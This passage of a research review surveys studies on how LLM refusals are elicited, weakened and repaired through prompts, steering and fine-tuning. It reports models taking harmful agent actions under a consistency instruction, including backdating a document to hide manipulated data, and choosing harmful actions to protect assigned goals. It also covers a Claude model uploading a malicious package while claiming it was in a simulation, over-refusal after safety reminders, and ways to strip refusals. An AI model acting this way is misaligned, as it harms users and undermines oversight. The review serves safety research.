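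A reminder may improve a model's judgement when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when they combined information from a long text. The researchers added a system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information. The last column of the table applies the formula for d′, counting every safe response as a refusal.

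| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 2.8 → 3.4 |

Both models refused more readily and also separated harmful from harmless requests better. The elicitation view predicts this, since the models were told to look for harm but not where to find it. But the rise in mistaken refusals was large for GPT-5.2, which refused nearly six times as many harmless requests.

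Reminders also help models that act through tools, but unevenly. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a warning reduced the attack success rate for most models and most kinds of risk. It made little difference to the Claude models, which already had low rates.

### The language and the user

Models that refuse reliably in English often give more harmful answers in other languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for a reason inside three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. For each of eight languages, they picked the five features that best predicted harmful answers, the five that best predicted safe answers, and the five that best identified the language.

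In the late layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the directions of the harmful-answer features were fairly similar to those of the language features, but in the late layers of Gemma 2 the two sets were largely separate. In all three models, the English safety features had the least in common with those of other languages, so a safety method developed in English may not transfer to other languages.

Changing the features confirmed that the overlap matters. Switching off the harmful-answer features for Hindi made all three models safer, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their answers in Hindi. When the researchers replaced Vietnamese safety features in Qwen with Chinese ones, harmful answers fell by 4 percentage points, while the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. These experiments changed only a few features in one layer at a time, and they don't show whether a safety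 prompt written in English works in other languages.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that the effect of safety interventions on groups of interacting models reversed depending on which of 16 languages was used. It suggests that such interventions move risk from the openly harmful answers that tests measure to group behaviour and other languages, which are rarely tested. It compares this to a person with agoraphobia who always carries a water bottle in case of panic, and so never learns that they can survive panic without it. The comparison suggests a possible mechanism but is not evidence that models work this way.

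A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 100 requests, most of them harmful but worded to sound less so. The model answered 39% of them with no description of the user, 13% when the user was described as unlawful, and 46% when the user was described as curious. The rise to 46% is weak evidence, because saying that the user preferred coffee to tea raised the rate to 42%.

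Steering had a larger effect. The model answered 53% of the requests when the researchers steered its activations away from the idea of a selfish user, compared with 42% when they steered it directly away from refusing. They found that some descriptions of the user led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably, so a change of role may affect how it interprets a request as well as whether it refuses.

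### One sentence about consistency

A record of earlier bad conduct can affect a model much more when the prompt tells the model to act consistently with it. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *History Anchors* in which an agent has taken three harmful actions and must choose the next one. In one scenario, the agent has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for the material, and used it to plan its revision. Each scenario offers four options: report the problem and stop, pause for a review, carry on, or do something worse.

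Seventeen models made these choices under two system prompts. The prompts differed only in one sentence, an instruction to stay consistent with earlier conduct. The table shows how often some of the models chose either of the two unsafe options.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
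| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The sentence had little effect when all three earlier actions were safe, and no model then chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time. When one of the three was unsafe, the rate rose to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below until two of the actions were unsafe, when it rose to 76%.

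The exact percentages are less certain than the overall effect. Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe action 91% of the time in the main experiment but about 70% in a second one with the same instruction and three unsafe actions. Gemini's rate without the sentence fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options. Reordering made little difference for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

### Missing safety or obedience?

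The four leading models clearly had some disposition to behave safely. Without the added sentence, they abandoned the harmful course in every scenario, even though the record contained three bad examples. According to the persona selection model, such a record should make a bad character more probable, but by itself it changed none of their choices.

The models also could not obey the added sentence safely, because both safe options broke with the earlier conduct. Most of their choices look like obedience. Rodríguez Salgado reports that models often went further than continuing the earlier conduct. In a scenario about a student who had manipulated research data, nine of the 17 models chose to backdate a document to hide the manipulation. But the published average harm scores imply that the four leading models usually did only what the instruction required and rarely chose the worst option.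 Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 5 of the 100 scenarios, and the other three chose it in between 8 and 24.

Still, the instruction is a poor excuse for the model's behaviour, since it made a general request for consistency and didn't mention harm. A model that puts such a request above avoiding harm isn't safe to use as an agent, because the record of its earlier actions may come from a faulty program, another model or an attacker.

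A useful control would tell the models directly to choose a harmful option. If they refused but still obeyed the request for consistency, they would be failing to notice that being consistent also means choosing harm, and a cue to check for harm might be enough. If they obeyed both instructions, the problem would be that they put following instructions ahead of avoiding harm, and the developer would probably have to train them to prioritise differently.

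Rodríguez Salgado's explanation is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but models treat a record of past actions as a demonstration of how to behave. More capable models are better at following demonstrations, which could explain why the small models Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano changed so little. However, these models may also just be worse at following instructions.

The test gave the models little chance to do better. It switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it and let the models reply only with the name of an action, so they couldn't object to the instruction. Rodríguez Salgado didn't test whether adding a sentence that told the model to put safety first would undo the effect.

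### Describing an action and taking it

Many safety tests judge what a model writes, but an agent also chooses actions. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) compared what Qwen2.5-32B writes with the actions it chooses. They wrote 94 conflicts in which the model could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, then presented the same conflicts in different ways.

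They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

P(harmful) = P(decides) × P(harmful, if it decides)

The model counts as having decided if it either takes the harmful action or refuses and gives up the goal. It doesn't count if the model does something else, such as asking for help, or never reaches the point of choosing.

| How the model responds | Decides | Harmful, if it decides | Harmful overall |
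|---|---|---|---|
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| Calls a tool | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Explores a mailbox with tools | 16% | about 18% | 2.8% |

In the first two versions, the prompt contained all the relevant facts. Replacing the sentence with a tool call raised the harmful rate by 26 percentage points. The model also did something else slightly more often when it had to call a tool, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the increase. A refusal test based only on written answers would have made this model look considerably safer than it was.

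The mailbox version could mislead a tester in the other direction, by making the model look safer. The model had to find the relevant messages and work out that a harmful action would preserve its goal. The harmful rate was only 2.8%, but in 84% of runs the model never reached a decision. When the messages were already open, the rate was 25.4%, and when the prompt also said that only the harmful action would preserve the goal, it was 45.3%. An agent that was better at finding information might therefore do more harm. But when this model did reach a decision in the mailbox version, it usually refused, so its failure to find the facts doesn't fully explain the low rate. Other models, especially newer ones, may behave differently.

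A prompt that misdescribes the situation can also affect what a model does in the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

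Anthropic initially accepted that the models believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after showing the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", and it resembles self-jailbreaking.

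The models in these exercises were asked to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, so the results are limited evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that a model that recognises danger in isolation won't necessarily act on it hours into a task.

### Interfering with activations

Changing a model's internal activations, rather than its prompt, can also weaken its refusals. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to the activations of chat models that had refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%.

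When steered at random, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time. Damage to the model doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers counted nonsense as safe, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 1% at the steering strength they used. Refusal therefore survived most random changes, but a developer who steers a model for an unrelated purpose takes a small risk that it will comply with any given harmful request.

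Directions with an innocent meaning were no safer. Of 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one of the requests, and one of the most effective represented "brand identity". A feature that worked on one request often failed on others, so a developer couldn't just list the dangerous features and avoid them.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's direction and the refusal direction predicted most of the effect. Removing the steering vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the effect, which is good evidence that the overlap was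 a cause.

Korznikov and colleagues, however, found almost no overlap between their harmful features and the refusal direction. Both results can be right. Steering towards a trait may push the model directly towards or away from refusing. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with the refusal direction, so steering along it may instead disturb the process that leads the model to refuse. Steering in the early and middle layers did the most damage, which fits this explanation.

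*Steering Externalities* (2026) adds that steering for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. If safety training mainly affects the first few words, as Qi and colleagues found, even a small change there could produce a harmful answer.

### Can a model correct itself while being steered?

Some models recover from steering without help. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model answered a question about probability by discussing body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a much better answer.

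The model restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for an overall success rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials, so the restarts weren't just a habit of speech.

The researchers then added an instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a drift off topic. The 70-billion-parameter model now restarted in 31.7% of its responses and succeeded in 14.8%. About half of its restarts still worked, so the instruction made the model try more often but didn't make it better at correcting itself. Gupta and Tanwisuth's safety prompts had a similar effect, increasing refusals more than they improved judgement.

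Training produced the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on examples of self-correction written by a Claude model. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. It seems to have learned to imitate self-correction without becoming better at it. The experiment tested only one training method, without steering, and a model that practised while being steered might learn more.

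A model may not need special awareness of the steering to notice that its answer is off topic. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter model the beginnings of its own off-topic answers with the steering turned off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched test with the steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases. Reading the off-topic text was sometimes enough to prompt a correction, and steering made the correction harder.

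Correcting itself may help a steered model stay on topic afterwards more than on-topic text alone does. The researchers scored what the model wrote next after three different beginnings. It averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of good on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own correction. The correction may have been better context than the other passage, or the act of correcting may have changed the model's internal state in a way that helped it resist the steering.

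All this steering was towards irrelevant topics. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test whether a model could recover from steering towards harmful answers, which may be entirely on topic and so less likely to make the model restart. A model that resists steering could also resist a developer's attempt to make it safer, since it can't distinguish changes that are meant to help from those that aren't.

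### Moral self-correction

Prompts that ask a model to make its answers less biased or toxic, a method called *moral self-correction*, often work, but researchers disagree about how. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the view that the correction is superficial, citing earlier evidence that it barely reduces signs of immorality in the model's activations. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the prompts do shift activations along meaningful directions, and that steering along those directions changes behaviour even more than the prompts do. A small shift could change the answer while leaving most of the model's internal state as it was.

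Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, tested whether a model needs to recognise a stereotype to avoid it. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a child crying alone in a playground, and the model must say which of them lacks empathy or choose "not answerable". The prompt asks for an unbiased answer. In a separate question, the model must say whether a text stereotypes a particular group. When the model had corrected itself successfully, it got this second question right only 63% to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between yes and no.

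Training that explained in detail why a situation involved a stereotype usually left models worse at self-correction than no extra training did. Telling them what to do, such as to treat men and women equally, worked much better. ThinkSafe likewise got better results from a plain instruction to refuse.

Models may therefore respond to a moral prompt with a simple rule rather than a moral judgement. The scenarios never say who lacks empathy, so "not answerable" is always correct, and a model could get a perfect score by choosing it every time. A better test would mix in scenarios where the text identifies the person, because a model that relied on the rule would get those wrong.

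## Does elicited safety survive further fine-tuning?

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own documents, customer questions or code, and this can remove the models' refusals even when the companies don't intend to change them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless training this takes. They used two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They kept one copy of each as it was, trained another on 256 safety examples, and trained a third on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every copy on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-and-answer dataset. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

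| Model | Before | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen, original chat model | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% |

The models went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, so 25 updates to the weights were enough. Recovery was even quicker. Another 10 safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples did the same.

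Like the R1-ACT and ThinkSafe models, the versions with 256 safety examples refused far more reliably after light training. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both versions were less safe than the original chat models, and the same happened after fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction dataset. A 0% attack success rate therefore did not show that the refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

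Besides weakening refusals, the fine-tuning badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the Llama model with 256 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. It lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' description of the loss of ability as comparatively limited. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models scored only 28% to 31%. The Qwen results are better evidence that safety is especially fragile, because those models lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples while their attack success rates rose above 60%.

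### The path from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues think the fine-tuned models still detect harm but no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They call the step from detection to refusal *output routing*. Their evidence comes from the models' weights and activations.

To find out which weights refusals depend on, they took 100 harmful requests with refusals and calculated how the probability of each refusal would change with small changes to the weights. If g is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability for one request, they average over the N requests:

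F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

This matrix estimates the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to its weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Moving the weights a small distance α in that direction changes the output distribution by about ½λα².

Before the extra safety training, refusals depended on fewer directions than answers to science questions did. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. The safety training reduced λ about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, λ rose again in the last layers, by a factor of 11.2 in part of the final one. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding increase was a factor of only 1.2.

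This could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the refusal, so λ will be low in a model that refuses confidently and will tend to be higher in one that has stopped refusing. That can't be the whole explanation, because λ kept falling in the middle layers. But the aligned models were in the flat state when the harmless training began, and the flatness didn't protect them.

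The other measurement compares the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its response. Guo and colleagues define a margin:

m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

Suppose that for some harmful request, the best refusal word scores 12.0 and the best compliance word 11.7. The margin is +0.3, so a model that always picks the higher-scoring word refuses. Harmless fine-tuning raises the compliance score by 0.5, to 12.2. The margin is now −0.2 and the model complies, although the refusal score hasn't changed. If a few safety examples then raise the refusal score by 0.5, the margin returns to +0.3 and the model refuses again.

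The real models behaved roughly like this. When the researchers converted the activations at each layer into word scores, the fine-tuned model's refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers. Its compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

They then tried *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one model into another while it runs. They gave both models the same harmful request, copied the aligned model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and calculated how much of the lost margin this restored:

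share restored = (m_patched − m_fine-tuned) / (m_aligned − m_fine-tuned)

Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the lost margin. In the example above, that would raise the margin from −0.2 to about +0.28. Patching in the opposite direction made the aligned model favour compliance.

The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it seems. After the final layer, the model only has to rescale its activations and convert them into word scores, so patching in the aligned model's final activations will produce nearly the aligned model's scores, whichever layers the fine-tuning damaged. The smaller effect of patching earlier layers is more informative, since it means the fine-tuned model's later layers could still turn a safer state towards compliance. Transplanting the *weights* of the last few layers would be a stronger test of whether the damage is there.

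### If safety is cheap to elicit, is it cheap to reverse?

These results suggest that the ease of eliciting safety, which makes the approach attractive, may also make its results fragile. If a model can already both refuse and comply, a small change is enough to make it refuse, so a small change in the other direction should be enough to make it comply again.

The argument is plausible, but eliciting refusal and reversing it don't have to take the same amount of training. The first depends on how far the model starts from the point where its answer flips, and the second on how far past that point training has taken it. A model that starts at a margin of −1 needs a shift of just over 1 to refuse. If training continues until the margin is +6, reversing the refusal takes a shift of 6.

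Ordinary training makes this difficult, however, because the push on the correct word shrinks as the word becomes more likely. In Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the push is 1 minus the word's probability. If only two words are possible, a margin of +2 gives the refusal word a probability of 88%, so the push is 0.12. At a margin of +6, the push is 0.0025. Training therefore almost stops once the model refuses reliably, and more examples of the same kind add little protection. This would explain why using about 40 times as many safety examples only reduced the Llama model's attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning from 85.7% to 59.6%.

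Training on more varied refusals may help safety survive further fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained models on refusals with four levels of variety, from one fixed sentence repeated throughout to refusals rewritten in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared models with equal safety rates and the later training was harmless. A developer can therefore make refusals harder to reverse by varying the examples, without necessarily using more of them.

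When a model learns to be safe also affects how well its safety lasts. Maini and colleagues' SafeLM, which had safety material in its pretraining data, lost much less of its safety in later mathematics training than a model pretrained on ordinary web text did. Building safety into pretraining is expensive, but this result shows that safety can be made harder to reverse.

The argument also gives no reason to prefer supplying safety from outside by ordinary fine-tuning. The refusals in Guo and colleagues' larger safety set came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and harmless training undid their effect too, so a behaviour that is easy to reverse was not necessarily latent in the model before training.

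In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples repaired the damage that 100 harmless examples had done to refusals. The comparison is a little misleading, because the safety examples trained refusal directly while the harmless ones weakened it as a side effect. That side effect may be avoidable, so developers may be able to protect refusals without giving up fine-tuning.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general reason to expect safety to fade. They call a model *elastic* if a simple procedure can return it almost to its original behaviour with far less data than the alignment training used. They predict that an aligned model will tend to drift back towards what it learned in pretraining.

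In this argument, a language model is a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a dataset well needs fewer bits to store it. A model with limited capacity can't compress every dataset perfectly. If it has to accommodate a small new dataset, it compresses the data best overall by continuing to compress the largest dataset well.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on every spring, and a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one. For a dataset Dᵢ, size plays the part of stiffness:

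F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

ΔKLᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from dataset i. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should change about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem behind this assumes the model learns all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and their order may matter as much as their size. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues identify as its main theoretical limitation.

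Their experiments provide some independent support. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on much smaller numbers of negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive but lost this faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. Safety followed a similar pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

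If a base model already refuses some harmful requests, elasticity predicts that a model drifting back towards it should keep some refusals and shouldn't become much less safe than the base model. Guo and colleagues' models seem to have become less safe than that. They gave harmful answers to between 60% and 86% of requests, whereas Yu and colleagues' intact Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 base models did so for 33% and 48%. The two studies used different harmful requests, so the comparison is only rough.

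A simpler explanation is that all 100 harmless examples showed the model following an instruction, so it learned to follow instructions more readily. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by fine-tuning a base model on the same 100 examples. If the base model also became much more willing to answer harmful requests, the examples would be teaching compliance, and the drift towards pretraining couldn't fully explain the result.

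Other results suggest that the drift is real but incomplete. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked Dolly's harmless examples by the size of the gradient each produced, then trained models on different parts of the ranking. Examples with large gradients were often short-answer tasks, where the expected reply was much terser than the model's usual replies. The table compares models trained on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients to models trained on the 20% closest to the median. Distances are KL divergences, and lower means closer.

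| Model and examples | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The high-gradient examples moved both models further towards their pretrained versions and made them lose more safety, as elasticity predicts. But the Llama model was still much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so a model can apparently lose a lot of safety without getting close to its pretrained version.

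A model may retain traces of its safety training even after its behaviour has returned to its starting point. Huang and colleagues made a small Gemma model safe, then trained it until its safety rate had returned to the original level. They then measured the probability it gave to each token of the safe responses from the earlier training. The typical probability was about 25% in a model with no safety training, 32% in one that had received 128 steps of it, and 35% in one that had received 1,024 steps. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain why the amount of earlier safety training still matters.

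### Recovery or relearning?

Guo and colleagues interpret the recovery after 10 examples as a sign that the model's internal representation of harm survived. They also recovered some refusals without training, by starting each response with an apology. This reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

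An apology adds no information about harm, but a model can follow it with a refusal without recognising that a request is harmful. The same kind of opening made Wang and colleagues' base model refuse most harmless requests. Guo and colleagues report no over-refusal test for the apology or for the 10-example repair, so some of the recovered safety may be indiscriminate refusal. After the 50-example repair, two of the eight models they tested also lost 11 and 13 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

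In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks (writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems or summarising conversations), then repaired them with a single example of refusing to explain how to bypass security checks. The ranges in the table cover the three tasks.

| Model | Attack success rate originally | After task training | After one safety example |
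|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 7.6–30.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 12.1% | 14.5–33.9% | 9.1–10.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 29.4–45.2% | 16.4–18.5% |

Each model ended up slightly safer than it was originally, and the differences between the models remained. This is fairly good evidence that the example restored an existing disposition. If it had simply taught the models to refuse everything that looked harmful, Mistral should have ended near 0% too. The models also kept nearly all their accuracy on the new tasks, so they hadn't started refusing ordinary work.

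One example can be enough because different refusals change the weights in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues compared the main directions of the gradient from a single general refusal with those from a large set of safety examples. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means the directions coincide. The choice of example still matters. In another experiment with Llama 2, general refusals reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% or less, while refusals about one kind of harm left it between 0.6% and 16.4%.

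These results don't show where the disposition came from. All the models had been through safety training before the harmless fine-tuning, so they may have recovered quickly because they were relearning behaviour they had already been trained to show. To find out, we would need to know how many examples it originally took to train the models to refuse.

Guo and colleagues used 256 examples to make the Llama model safe and only 10 to repair it, but these numbers don't establish that installing safety takes more examples than repairing it. The 256 examples went to a chat model whose attack success rate was already just 6.2%, and the researchers don't report whether 10 would have been enough. *LIMA* offers a rough comparison from a base model, which didn't refuse reliably after training on 13 toxic or malicious prompts. That suggests that installing reliable refusal takes more than ten examples,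 although the model was older and the test was tiny.

The best evidence for relearning is Huang and colleagues' finding that models become safe faster in a second round of safety training than in the first. The more safety training a model had received in the first round, the faster it recovered in the second. Since the models were equally unsafe when the second round began, the difference must come from what remained of the first round's training.

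Some of the quick recovery is therefore probably relearning, but pretraining could account for the rest. The missing experiment is to give a base model the same 1 or 10 examples that repaired the chat models. If it refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the disposition to do so would have come largely from pretraining. If it needed hundreds of examples, the quick repairs would mostly be evidence that earlier safety training has lasting effects.

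### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If training on harmless data weakens refusals, a developer might prevent this by limiting how the training changes the model. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, a method that favours weights where small changes hardly affect the training loss. The table gives attack success rates after 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
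|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original chat model | 75.4%, 71.2% | 2.4%, 44.8% | 63.3%, 68.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6%, 67.6% | 11.0%, 31.2% | 42.1%, 49.4% |
| Qwen, original chat model | 63.6%, 57.9% | 4.5%, 9.1% | 32.7%, 60.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5%, 57.6% | 2.5%, 16.7% | 24.5%, 34.2% |

LoRA worked much better than ASAM, although both generally protected the models less after 5,000 examples. LoRA also preserved general knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the original Llama model scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore have protected safety by changing the model less, rather than by protecting output routing in particular. The experiment didn't measure how well the models learned from the new examples under each method, so it can't show whether either method reduced that learning.

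In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the LoRA settings that gave the best accuracy on each new task, as a developer would. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model originally gave harmful answers to 5.1% of harmful requests. After it was trained on mathematics, science, multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, the rate was between 3.6% and 7.8%. Safety often worsened during the first two passes through the data, then improved while accuracy kept rising. The researchers don't know why safety recovered.

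The mathematics set contained about 7,500 problems, so fine-tuning on many harmless examples doesn't necessarily destroy safety, even without a special defence. Alpaca may be riskier because it teaches a model to follow all kinds of instructions. Guo and colleagues' training settings may also have been harsher. Their results show that harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals very quickly, but most developers who use LoRA for a narrow task should expect less damage.

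Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a model can be rated unsafe because its answers no longer make sense. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a small Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge rated many of these answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful answers reached 48.7%. Even for coherent models, the choice of test affected whether training appeared to reduce safety. Mathematics training made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

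A developer can also leave out the harmless examples that damage safety most. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, choosing examples with gradients near the median rather than at random roughly halved the attack success rate, from 12.7% to 5.8% for Qwen and from 9.8% to 4.9% for Llama. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower. Guo and colleagues instead selected examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Under their training settings, this usually helped, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every case.

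Other methods try to preserve what the model learned earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones, and adapts existing remedies for it. SafeLoRA adjusts LoRA's changes to fit the difference between the aligned model's weights and its base model's. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the most accurate SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers after mathematics training from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than one point of accuracy. After science training, it raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7% and lost four points of accuracy.

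Repairing a model after fine-tuning may be easier than protecting it during fine-tuning. Repair with Zhang and colleagues' single example took one or two minutes of computing and restored safety better than most of the defences they compared it with. But a repair works only if the person fine-tuning the model wants it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who doesn't can also deliberately remove its safety with further training.

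## Can narrow training bring out or reverse a model's whole character?

Fine-tuning can change much more about a model than how often it refuses. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, revisit an experiment that several of them reported in 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

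Another copy of the model learned from the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. That copy gave almost no hostile answers to ordinary questions. The original model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions asked. A judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

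A model can become misaligned in this way without losing its refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests, because the change mostly affects answers to harmless questions. The misalignment also doesn't occur in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared when the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it.

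### A character the model already knew

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: the training strengthens a hostile persona, the model responds to the intent that the data implies, or the breadth comes from the training process itself. The persona selection model, in which unrequested insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious, combines the first two.

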